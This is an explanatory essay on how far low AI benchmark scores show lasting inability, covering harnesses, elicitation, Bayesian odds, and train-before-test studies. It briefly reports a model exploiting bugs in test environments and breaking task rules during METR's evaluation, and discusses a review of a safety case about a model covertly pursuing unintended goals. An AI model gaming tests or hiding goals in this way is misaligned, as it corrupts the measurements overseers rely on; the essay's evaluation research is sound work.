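# What low AI scores show in domains no developer has trained for

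## What a low score measures and what it leaves open

AI developers and outside evaluators estimate what a model can do by giving it a fixed set of tasks, called a benchmark, and counting how many it completes. The leading models score near the ceiling on some benchmarks and badly on others. A low score may mean that the model lacks the skill and has no prospect of acquiring it soon. It may also mean that nobody has tried to give it the skill by writing training tasks for the domain, building tools for it, or spending a week working out how best to phrase the questions. The score alone doesn't show which explanation is right. The difference matters because a gap that exists only because nobody has tried to close it can close quickly once somebody has a reason to try.

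A developer first trains a language model on a very large body of text, and often images, and then trains it further. This further training can include fine-tuning, which uses a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. An evaluator then writes the instructions (the prompt), connects the model to tools, allows it some number of attempts and grades the output. Each of these steps affects the score, so the score reflects the whole set-up, of which the model is only one part.

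### One model, several scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games that come without instructions. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on its public games when it ran inside the benchmark's official program. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the failure to that program. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn, and it dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with automatic summaries. The same model then scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as much text along the way. (OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.)

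OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but the organisation that runs the benchmark later measured a similar effect on a newer model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in the standard program and 99.9% in one that preserves its reasoning and summarises long conversations. Scores in the standard program ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning effort selected, while those in the other program were above 96% at every effort setting. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. A shared minimal program makes models from different companies comparable, while a program that uses the developer's own features comes closer to showing what the model can do in practice.

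A model's scaffold, or harness, is the program around it that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. According to *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the harness turns raw feedback from the task into something the model can read, selects which history the model sees, carries out the model's proposed actions, decides when to retry or stop, stores notes, and enforces budgets. The researchers ran four harnesses with several models on six benchmarks and found that the ranking of the harnesses changed with the model and the task, although OpenCode did best overall. This makes it hard to remove the harness's effect on scores by picking one neutral harness for every model, because a harness that suits one model may hold another back.

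Changing the harness can move a score by more than the gap between rival models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the software benchmark SWE-bench Pro in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. Six leading models differed by at most 4.9 points in the standardised harness. They collect striking cases for a position paper, so their figures are a poor guide to the typical effect. They also limit their claim to long tasks with many steps of tool use. That limit seems right, because when the research institute Epoch AI varied the prompt and sampling settings on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread no larger than chance would give.

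Chance affects scores more when a benchmark has few tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a test of a Claude Sonnet model on 15 simulated customer-service tasks. The model averaged 0.733, and a complete rerun with the same configuration gave 0.867, a difference of two tasks. Changing only the scaffold moved scores by up to four tasks, so much of the apparent scaffold effect at this sample size could be due to chance.

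Grading also affects scores, sometimes more than anything else does. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests frontier models, tried to estimate the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The model often exploited bugs in the test environment or broke the rules of the task. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

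Problems with the connection to a model can lower its score. When Epoch AI ran openly available models through different hosting companies, some hosts refused requests because of traffic limits and others returned empty or truncated answers. An evaluator who does not read the logs will grade these failures as wrong answers.

Evaluators try to get past such obstacles through elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, repeated attempts or light training to draw out the best performance a trained model can give. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this across its work on risk. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common techniques, such as prompting the model to break a task down, giving it access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of the model criticise each other. It cites research in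 which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

### Untargeted domains

Elicitation works on whatever training has left in the model, and developers have spread their training very unevenly.

Developers have given coding the most attention. Epoch AI dates the current wave of reinforcement learning (RL) to OpenAI's o1, which learned from maths and coding problems with answers that a computer can check. A trade in training material has since developed, and ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes data vendors buying companies' code repositories, including the bugs and the engineers' repairs. A developer can give its model the code from before a repair and test the model's own attempt. A simulated workplace like this, with tasks and a grading rule, is called an RL environment. Coding also has commercial products, such as Claude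 Code and OpenAI's Codex, which give developers a reason to keep improving the tools around the model.

An untargeted domain is a field for which no developer has built dedicated training data, training environments or tools. It has had no targeted effort, meaning work aimed at raising performance in that one domain, from a few days of prompt writing to a large training run.

Most domains have had some targeted training, but less than coding. According to ChinaTalk, vendors also sell training environments for cyber security, finance, law and biology. In another of its examples, a developer that wants its model to make better slide decks can order a working copy of PowerPoint and a marking scheme written by consultants or designers, then let the model practise. Making slides then counts as a targeted domain, though one environment is very little compared with what coding has received.

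Developers also have different priorities. In an interview for *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Chetan Rane, who heads the agents and RL environments product at the data company Scale AI, described some laboratories going after coding, others business customers and others consumers. A low score from one company's model may therefore reflect that company's priorities, and a rival's model may do much better on the same tasks.

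Training aimed at one domain can also help in another. If this spillover were complete, it would hardly matter which domains developers had targeted. Rane told Kantrowitz that "some amount of generalization happens" in RL but that it has fundamental limitations. This is an industry opinion, given without a measurement, and Rane has a commercial stake in those limitations because Scale AI sells training for particular tasks. For these reasons, stating what developers have built for a domain, and roughly how much, is more informative than only labeling the domain targeted or untargeted.

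### Three questions about the same score

People consult a low score for different purposes, and they are often asking different things:

1. The elicitation question: could this model do the task with better prompts and tools?
2. The training question: could this model do the task after further training?
3. The forecasting question: will later models do the task?

(Light fine-tuning straddles the first two. Evaluators commonly count it as elicitation when they think it only brings out a skill the model already has, which is not always easy to establish.)

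A study can answer the training question and leave the elicitation question open, as one did for reading analog clocks. Fu, González and colleagues (2025), in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, consistently misread their computer-drawn clock faces. They suspected the training data was the cause, because pictures of clocks on the internet tend to show only a few times, especially 10:10. After they fine-tuned the model on some of their own images, it read other clocks of the same type with only occasional errors, so the answer to the training question was yes for that type of clock. They report no attempt to fix the problem with prompts or tools, so the elicitation question remains open for GPT-4o.

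Without fine-tuning, a later model, GPT-4.1, read the ordinary clocks with an average error of just under four minutes. Making the hands thinner and adding arrowheads raised the average error to 62 minutes, largely because the model sometimes mistook one hand for another. It had probably learned to tell the hands apart by their thickness. Fine-tuning on 300 further images of each kind of clock cut the average error to 34 seconds on the ordinary clocks but only to 48 minutes on the altered ones, even though a person would hardly notice the difference between the two tasks.

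Later models have improved on harder clocks too. ClockBench is a separate test with more varied clock faces, on which people score about 90%. When the test launched, the best model scored 13.3%, The Decoder reported. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the top model at 50.1%. Progress has been fast, but models still score far below people. The two figures don't show why the score rose. Developers may have added clocks to their training data, or clock reading may have improved as models got better in general.

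### How much effort

Fu and colleagues showed that GPT-4.1 still misread altered clocks after fine-tuning on 300 examples of each kind. They did not try 30,000, so the experiment supports a claim about a small amount of training and very little else. They doubt that fine-tuning is an efficient way to fix such failures, but they also expect companies to fix clock reading soon because synthetic clocks are cheap to make, and both views can be right.

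Durable incapability is an inability that would persist after a stated amount of targeted effort over a stated period. Someone who asserts it has to fill in both the amount and the period, or nobody can check the claim. Three rough sizes of effort cover most of the cases that come up:

- Days of prompt and tool work. One or two people rewrite the instructions, repair the harness and allow more attempts. OpenAI's change of two settings on ARC-AGI-3 is an effort of this kind. Fine-tuning on a few hundred ready-made images is not much larger.
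- A small team for some months. That is time to write and grade a collection of practice tasks, build a scaffold suited to the domain and fine-tune an existing model on the results.
- A training run costing millions of dollars. The developer buys or builds environments in bulk and makes the domain a goal of training.

Even the largest of these sums is small for a leading developer. Epoch AI cites a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year. That money would cover many domains, and the report describes only a discussion. Still, it suggests that a domain can go without a multi-million-dollar effort simply because developers have higher priorities.

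If a model still fails after a few days of prompt work, that is decent evidence that a few more days will not help much, but weak evidence about whether a training run would. Conversely, a developer's success after an expensive training run does not show that a user could have done the same with the older model and a clever prompt.

Anyone using a low score needs to know how much effort went into preparing the model for the domain. Evaluators need to know because other people may get more out of the model than they did. In guidelines from 2024, METR recommended estimating what a moderate elicitation effort could reach, because thieves, laboratory staff or ordinary users might all improve on the model as it stands. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way and called its advice informed guesswork. People who write safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe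 enough in a stated setting) need to know because an argument based on a model's weakness fails once somebody supplies the missing preparation. Forecasters need to know because a domain that lags for lack of attention may catch up within months of a developer taking an interest, while one that has already received a large effort gives no such reason to expect a jump.

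## How far a low score should change a belief about inability

A low score is evidence that a model's inability is lasting only to the extent that the score is more likely if the inability is lasting than if a modest effort by developers would overcome it. In a domain no developer has trained for, a low score is likely in both cases, so it is only weak evidence of a lasting inability.

Developers can help distinguish inability from a lack of training by making a targeted effort to raise the score. The score should stay low if the model is incapable of the task and rise if it only lacked training. How well this test works depends on the size and quality of the effort.

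### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. In its odds form, the odds on a hypothesis after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by a likelihood ratio:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if durable) ÷ P(evidence if reachable)

Suppose a model scores 4% on a test of reading railway signalling diagrams, a domain no developer has prepared for. The test is invented and the numbers are illustrative. The inability is "durable" if the model would still fail after a small team had worked on the domain for six months, and the skill is "reachable" if a well-chosen effort of that size would give it to the model. An observer starts by giving each possibility a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1.

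| What the observer sees | Probability if durable | Probability if reachable | Likelihood ratio | Belief in durability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A low score with no preparation | 0.98 | 0.85 | 1.15 | 54% |
| Then a serious effort fails | 0.95 | 0.20 | 4.75 | 85% |
| Or a feeble effort fails | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.58 | 65% |
| Or a serious effort succeeds | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 7% |

(The last three rows are alternatives, and each starts from the 54% in the first.)

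The 0.85 leaves a 15% chance that other training has already given the model enough of a reachable skill to score well. The 0.20 allows for a competent team that picks the wrong method. A model with a durable inability still has a 5% chance of appearing to succeed, because answers can leak into the training data and graders can be too generous. The feeble effort might be two days of rewriting the prompt, which would bring out some reachable skills but not most.

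The first step is weak almost entirely because a low score has a probability of 0.85 even when the skill is reachable. If a durable inability made a low score certain, the ratio would be 1 ÷ 0.85, or 1.18, and the belief would still come to 54%. An evaluator who wants a low score to count for more has to make it less likely when the skill is reachable, and that takes preparation.

Testing more models adds little evidence if none of them has had any training for the domain, because their failures have a common cause. If ten such models from ten developers all failed the signalling test, multiplying ten ratios of 1.15 would give a belief of about 81%, which is too high because it treats each failure as independent evidence.

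The final belief also depends on the starting one. An observer who began at 20% would reach 22% after the low score and 58% after the serious effort failed. One who began at 80% would reach 82% and then 96%. They would still disagree, but the failed effort would move both of them much further than the low score did.

The percentages are not measurements. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) applied the same reasoning to a real argument, Google DeepMind's claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro was too weak to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. For each claim, they asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They declined to publish numerical likelihoods because the estimates would be highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped,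 and the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether their results carried over to real use.

Their verbal grades still followed the pattern of the example. The model's failures gave moderate support to the claim that it did not reliably show expert-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment. The two reviewers who did the weighing valued the discipline of the exercise but did not find its outputs directly useful. The same seems true of the arithmetic above, which helps identify the assumption that most affects the result but does not produce a figure worth quoting.

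### The parallel with statistical power

How far a low score should change a belief about inability depends mostly on the test's power, which is the probability that it detects an effect when the effect is real. In the worked example, the power to detect a reachable skill is 15% for the unprepared benchmark, 40% for the feeble effort and 80% for the serious effort. Researchers planning a medical trial commonly aim for 80%. A failed trial with 15% power would be poor grounds for calling a drug useless, and a failed benchmark in an untargeted domain is similarly poor grounds for concluding that a skill is out of reach.

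A result that is even slightly more likely if something is absent than if it is present is some evidence of absence, so the popular slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is wrong if taken literally. The philosopher Elliott Sober reads it charitably as meaning that absence of evidence is typically not very much evidence of absence, which fits the step from 50% to 54%. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, prefers to read it as meaning that such evidence is typically not objective, because the likelihoods behind it lack an objective basis. His point applies to low scores too, since two reasonable people could replace the 0.85 with 0.95 or 0.6, and there is seldom any record of comparable cases to settle the disagreement.

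More attempts at a task give a more precise estimate of the current model's success rate with the current prompt. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses the rule of thumb that after K straight failures, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 divided by K. If a model fails a task 128 times out of 128, its true success rate could therefore still be as high as about 2.3%. A thousand further failures would push that bound well below 1%. They would be strong evidence that the model can't do the task as it stands, but very little evidence about what six months of training would do.

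### Performance and competence

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI evaluators did. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance to machines. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when asked to use that knowledge. A fluent English speaker who loses track of a sentence with four nested clauses still knows the grammar but has run out of working memory.

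His clearest example of hidden competence comes from infants, who drop their toys as though they didn't know that things fall. Researchers who suspected that poor motor control was the cause showed infants a puppet show in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated without support. The infants stared longer at the floating ones, which suggests that they expected objects to fall. Dropping toys had looked like ignorance because holding on to them also requires control of the hands.

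Some test formats create obstacles for models that people don't usually face. For example, some image classifiers label a pattern of noise "crossword puzzle". This is less strange given that the program must choose from a fixed list of labels and can't answer "some grey and black bars". Zhou and Firestone found that people given the same kind of restricted choice tended to agree with the machine more often than chance would predict. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* makes the same point about language models, citing work by Hu and Frank in which side demands of a task hid what a model could do.

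Firestone's distinction does not settle whether training could supply a missing skill. He gives English speakers who know no Mandarin as an example of real missing knowledge, and he is right that no change of test would reveal Mandarin in them. But most of them could learn some in a year of classes, so lacking a skill now does not mean being unable to acquire it. In the worked example, "reachable" covers both skills the model has but a poor test misses and skills it lacks but could soon acquire.

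One of Firestone's cases falls between the two. Many image classifiers labeled a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as "elephant". Geirhos and colleagues then trained classifiers on images in which texture no longer indicated the category, and these classifiers labeled such pictures as "cat". Firestone concludes that the networks could have used shape all along, but their earlier training had not required it. One could equally say that the new training gave them an ability they had lacked. Either way, the original failure was a poor guide to what different training data would achieve.

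Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt an old philosophical account of human ability, that people can do whatever they would do if they tried. In their version, slightly simplified, a model has a capability if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. The model here is only the trained network, and the background conditions include the prompt, the sampling settings and the scaffold.

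They don't assume that a model has intentions. "Trying" means that aiming at the task is the best explanation of the output, and they suggest a behavioural test for it. Ask a model for 23 + 34 and it answers 57. If it is trying to add, the answer should change when 23 becomes 24, and should stay the same when the question becomes "what is the sum of 23 and 34?". A model that has received the instruction to output 57 whatever the question will fail the first check. (The test has limits, which they acknowledge. In translation, for instance, almost any change to the input is a relevant one.)

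Harding and Sharadin recommend discarding outputs that were not attempts, such as refusals, before judging the rest. Training a model to decline harmful requests mostly changes how often it tries, and its success rate when it does try stays about the same. If most of the failures on a test were refusals or answers to some other question, the low score is very little evidence of inability. If the model clearly attempted the task and failed, the score is stronger evidence, but only of inability under the conditions tested.

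The definition also makes ability much easier to establish than inability. One set of conditions under which the model reliably succeeds is enough to show a capability. To show that the model lacks it, an evaluator would have to rule out every prompt and scaffold, which nobody can do. In practice, a verdict of "not able" means that somebody searched for a while and found nothing, so its strength depends on how thorough the search was.

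### Objections

This reasoning does not justify dismissing every failure on the grounds that nobody has tried hard enough, though people sometimes use that reply to evade the evidence. A claim of durable inability specifies an amount of effort and a period, and the opposing claim that the skill is reachable should do the same. If the specified effort fails, anyone who thought the skill was reachable should become less confident, as in the step from 54% to 85% in the probability of inability. A second serious failure, by another team with independent methods, would raise that probability to about 96%. Someone who responds by asking for ten times the effort is proposing a new hypothesis, which deserves no credit for surviving a test of the old one.

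A low score in a domain no developer has trained for is weak evidence of inability, and it is never evidence that the model would do well if trained. The essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* discusses a similar mistake by Earl Warren, a Californian politician who treated the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans during the Second World War as a sign that a secret network was waiting to act. Such a network might delay, but an absence of sabotage is still more likely if no network exists, so observing it has to lower the probability of one, even if only slightly.

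Failure can be good evidence of inability when the attempt was serious. Chimpanzees do not speak, but the reason may be their vocal tracts, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky in a human household and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Firestone takes this as good reason to think that chimpanzees lack the competence for language, since the researchers had removed the most obvious alternative explanation.

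Firestone's example from machines is more instructive because later work challenged it. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different. Ducklings can manage tasks of this kind, but the networks performed at or near chance. On one problem that people pick up from six examples, the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Kim and colleagues attributed the failure to the networks' feedforward design, in which signals pass through the layers in one direction only. Firestone treats the result as a deep difference, but he notes in passing that another group had found an architectural solution by inefficient brute force. That group's later paper, *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), concludes that feedback mechanisms might not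 be necessary. Although a million examples was a serious effort by ordinary standards, the failure was good evidence about those nine networks with that training but much weaker evidence about feedforward designs in general.

A better objection is that people who follow AI remember successes more than failures. They remember the benchmarks that looked hopeless and were then beaten within a year, but are much less likely to remember the ones where scores didn't improve, since an unchanged score is not news. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 lagging domains each received a serious effort and 8 caught up. Someone who remembers all 8 successes but only 2 of the 12 failures will think that effort works 80% of the time, when the true figure is 40%.

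Developers' choices bias the record in the same direction. Developers prefer domains where they expect training to work, such as those with answers a computer can check. The domains they haven't trained for may therefore be harder on average, which would make the lack of training itself weak evidence that a domain is hard.

Most of this objection is correct, and it should change the starting belief. An observer who has relied on famous catch-ups might reasonably move from 50% to something higher. But however often catch-ups happen, the low score is weak evidence, because an unprepared system would usually score low even on a skill within its reach. With a starting belief of 80%, the low score adds only two points. The remedy for biased memory is to list lagging domains before anyone knows how they will turn out, then record the effort each one received and the result. The list would need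 to include disappointments like the altered clock faces as well as quick gains like the one on ARC-AGI-3.

The last objection, from the opposite direction, is that almost any score will rise with enough training on the right material. For example, a model that does poorly on a virology quiz would very likely do better after further training on a very large number of virology papers. If every skill is reachable in this sense, calling one reachable is uninformative.

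A claim that a model lacks an ability conveys nothing without a limit on the effort spent trying to elicit it, which is why the worked example fixed the effort at a small team for six months. The right limit depends on who would be making the effort. A customer who reaches a model only through a company's website and can't fine-tune it can change little besides the prompt. A thief who steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) can train it on anything, and so can anyone who downloads a model whose weights are public. That is why OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight gpt-oss models on dangerous domains to see how capable they could become. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the amount of computing needed to bring out a capability by fine-tuning could measure how hard it is to elicit. They regard the fine-tuned network as strictly a new model, but accept that success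 after very little tuning is indirect evidence that the old one already had the ability.

A higher score also has to reflect the skill. A person who has memorised which vases in a collection are forgeries will get full marks on that collection but may not be able to spot other forgeries. Training a model on the benchmark's own questions creates much the same problem, so any effort to raise the score should use separate material, and the test afterwards should contain tasks the model has not seen.

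### What a low score does show

A low score can still be very good evidence of what a system can do now. If the test resembles ordinary use, the score shows roughly what a person with no special skill will get from the system today. A railway engineer deciding whether to rely on a chatbot for signalling diagrams this month should take a score of 4% at face value. She isn't going to spend six months training the chatbot, so it hardly matters to her whether the inability would last.

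A low score is also a usable baseline if the evaluator records the prompt, the tools and the number of attempts. A later team can then repeat the test under the same conditions and measure how much its own work has improved the score. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that without such a record, a claim about a model's capabilities is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

Even for present use, a test of the model working alone can understate what a person can do with its help. Harding and Sharadin point out that a model might be unable to write malware by itself while inexperienced programmers could still write malware using it. A person can notice a mistake, supply a missing fact or ask again. An evaluator who wants to know what unskilled users could achieve with the model therefore has to test them using it.

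## Finding out how much preparation a domain has had

Outsiders usually can't inspect a model's training data because developers keep most of it private, and nobody has a reliable way to tell from a finished model what it was trained on. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) write in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that existing detection methods are partly successful at best. Disclosure also seems to be getting worse. According to *Frontier Lag*, the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on how much they reveal, fell from 58 to 40 over the last two releases.

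An outsider has to infer how much preparation a domain has had from what developers say, which benchmarks they advertise, what they sell and what training material they buy. A more direct method for models with public weights is to give several of them the same extra training and see how much each improves.

### Signs of preparation

The best single sign of preparation is a developer's statement that it trained for a domain, as when Anthropic announced that it had worked on the cyber skills of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These statements rarely specify how much work was done. A developer could claim that a model has become better at finance after buying one training environment or after a team has spent a year on it. Developers also have reasons to keep quiet. A rival might copy a method that worked, and they gain little from announcing one that failed, although the failures would be the most important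 evidence.

Technical reports, which describe how a developer built a model, can reveal preparation that nobody announced. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues noticed a change in reports from late 2023 onwards. The teams behind Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP-Neo had begun mixing instruction data (example requests with suitable answers) into the first stage of training. The StableLM 2 team had rewritten some of its data to look more like question answering. The Gemma and Llama 3 teams had tried different mixtures of training text and used benchmark results to choose between them. Choosing a mixture this way can favour a benchmark even if the team writes no training material for it, which makes the practice easy to miss.

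A system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks, usually has more detail about testing than about training. It may also describe special training that the released model never had, such as OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss on dangerous domains, so readers have to check which version produced each score.

Launch tables are easier to find but harder to interpret. Google released Gemini 3 with results on nineteen benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls tables of that length commonplace. A benchmark's presence in a table shows that the developer measured the skill and liked the result enough to publish it, but not whether the developer trained for that skill. A missing benchmark could mean that the developer had no interest in the domain, or that it tried and got an embarrassing score. Epoch AI warns that developers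 can optimise a model for particular benchmarks without making it better in general, so high scores need some care too.

A product that depends on a skill is a sign of continuing work on that skill. But some products are general models with a new prompt and interface, and a developer can also train a skill for its own staff without releasing a product.

Purchases of training environments would be excellent evidence of preparation, but outsiders mostly see only vendors' advertisements, which show what is for sale but not who bought it or whether the buyer used it. Reports on developers' budgets, like the one about Anthropic, don't break down the spending by domain. Developers also build environments themselves, and purchase records wouldn't include those.

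### A graded checklist

These signs are too patchy to measure a domain's preparation precisely, but they are enough for a rough grade. The scale below is a working aid that nobody has validated.

| Grade | What a search finds | How much a low score says about lasting inability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No statement, published score, product or training material for the domain | Very little |
| 1 | Developers have trained for the format of the test or for a neighbouring domain | Little, but more if similar domains have improved without targeted effort |
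| 2 | Developers publish scores for the domain, or vendors sell environments for it, but nobody says they trained for it | Something: a few days or weeks of work have probably not been enough |
| 3 | A developer says it trained for the domain, or keeps improving a product that depends on the skill | A fair amount: some months of work by a small team have probably not been enough |
| 4 | Several developers have worked on the domain through successive models, with products and large purchases of training material | A great deal, for further efforts of a similar size and kind |

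On this scale, coding is grade 4. Law and finance are at least grade 2, since vendors sell environments for both. Clock reading was probably grade 0 when Fu and colleagues tested GPT-4o. Grade 0 only means a search found nothing, so the evaluator should record where they looked. Each grade applies to one model at one date, because a developer may have started work on the domain after training that model.

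The grades measure how much effort a developer put into a domain, but not the quality of that effort. If a developer spent months on a domain but used poor training data, a low score at grade 3 deserves less weight than the table gives it.

### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed, in work first released as a preprint in 2024, that preparation can account for nearly all of the difference between two groups of models. They use "training on the test task" for any practice that draws on knowledge of a test's tasks during training. They treat this as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, unlike training on the test's own questions, which is widely regarded as cheating.

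They took 56 base models, meaning models whose developers reported no fine-tuning, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, or weights. They tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. To compare models from before and after November 2023 at equal training compute, they fitted this equation:

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + error

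C is the compute spent on the first stage of training, and r is the score from guessing. The constant c is the amount of compute below which models do no better than guessing, and α is the rate of improvement above it. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. θ was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

They then fine-tuned every model on the same material for each test, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 maths examples for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on each test, which was not statistically significant. Older models gained far more from the extra training, and some that had scored no better than guessing gained more than ten points. The newer models had probably already seen plenty of similar material.

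To check this explanation, the researchers created the same gap on purpose. They fine-tuned copies of older models for one pass through the data and compared them with the untouched originals. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly larger leads than the actual newer models had. Further fine-tuning of both groups removed the lead.

Much of the preparation was for the format of the questions. On two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, evaluators normally check which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant advantage in that format. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, with all the options listed, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. The reverse change to MMLU cut their lead from about 7 points to 0.8. The newer models were better at multiple-choice questions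 but did not seem to know more.

A model's score without preparation can be misleading. The Pythia models, an older family with little exposure to such tasks, did no better than guessing at any size, so making them larger seemed to bring no benefit. After all the models received the same fine-tuning, Pythia's scores rose with compute along much the same line as those of Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. With 64,000 practice examples, the older models as a group began to beat guessing on MMLU at about one-twentieth of the compute they needed without that practice.

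With equal preparation, each model scored roughly as well as its compute predicted, so small models still scored low. The experiment shows that differences in preparation explained the gap between generations, but not that preparation can make up for a lack of general capability.

### Train-before-test

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed that evaluators give every model the same preparation before comparing them. The sporting world responded similarly to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

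Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied this idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, on up to 50,000 examples, which produced 1,464 trained models. They then measured how similar the model rankings were across benchmarks using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

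The average τ between two benchmarks was 0.52 without preparation and 0.76 with equal preparation. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks ranked two models in the same order roughly 76% of the time without preparation and 88% of the time with it. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The largest disagreements shrank most. For example, the average τ for NQ-Open, a question-answering benchmark, rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

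Before any fine-tuning, base models' rankings on predicting ordinary text from Wikipedia, StackExchange and arXiv also agreed with their rankings after preparation, at an average τ of 0.78. For models already trained to follow instructions, the figure was only 0.51. An outsider judging what a base model could learn may therefore benefit from considering its general quality as well as its score in the unprepared domain.

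Zhang and colleagues left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning gave odd results, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. That is reasonable in a study of rankings, but it makes preparation look more reliable at raising low scores than it is. The results are also limited to small models, with 14 billion parameters at most, and almost entirely to multiple-choice benchmarks.

Many specialised benchmarks also lack training data. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, get around this by training on the test questions without using their answers. They first apply RL with a single solved example, which teaches the model what a proper answer looks like. The model then answers each remaining question many times, and the training procedure rewards it for agreeing with its own most common answer. With a very small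 model on GSM8K, training and testing took about two hours, compared with more than ten for ordinary fine-tuning.

They tried this on a clinical benchmark in which a model reads a patient's history, examination findings and test results and names the diagnosis. The smallest Gemma model they tested rose from 21.9%, which is worse than guessing, to 42.3%. MedGemma, Google's medical version of Gemma, rose from 69.4% to 86%, so even a model prepared for medicine had scored lower because the task was unfamiliar. Two Qwen models reached scores similar to human doctors' scores.

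These are large gains from a small effort, but they come from the easier version of the benchmark, in which the model receives all the information at once. Wang and Heckel did not try the harder version, in which the model has to decide which tests to ask for. They checked that the gains on a maths benchmark carried over to questions left out of the training, but report no such check for the clinical benchmark. The method can also fail completely. When they skipped the solved example, another small model learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time and scored 25%.

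In maths, fine-tuned versions of one Qwen model had published scores averaging 27 points above the base model's, but the gap almost vanished once all the models had received the same preparation. Some of the original gap may reflect differences in how teams ran their tests. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which had learned from a stronger model's answers, kept a consistent lead, so familiarity did not explain every difference.

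The choice of training data also affects how much a model improves. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four sources, and its score on a maths benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. A model that improves little after training on one dataset might therefore still learn the task from another.

### Spillover and the general factor

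A domain at grade 0 may still have benefited from training aimed at other domains. The stronger this spillover usually is, the more strongly a low score suggests a durable inability, because general training would probably have raised the score already if the skill were within reach. The odds calculation in the previous section used an 85% chance of a low score when the skill is within reach. If strong spillover reduced that chance to 50%, a low score would raise the probability of a durable inability from 50% to 66%, instead of to 54%.

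Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Part of this correlation comes from comparing older models with newer ones. As Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task, so a benchmark that covers a long period will correlate with most others.

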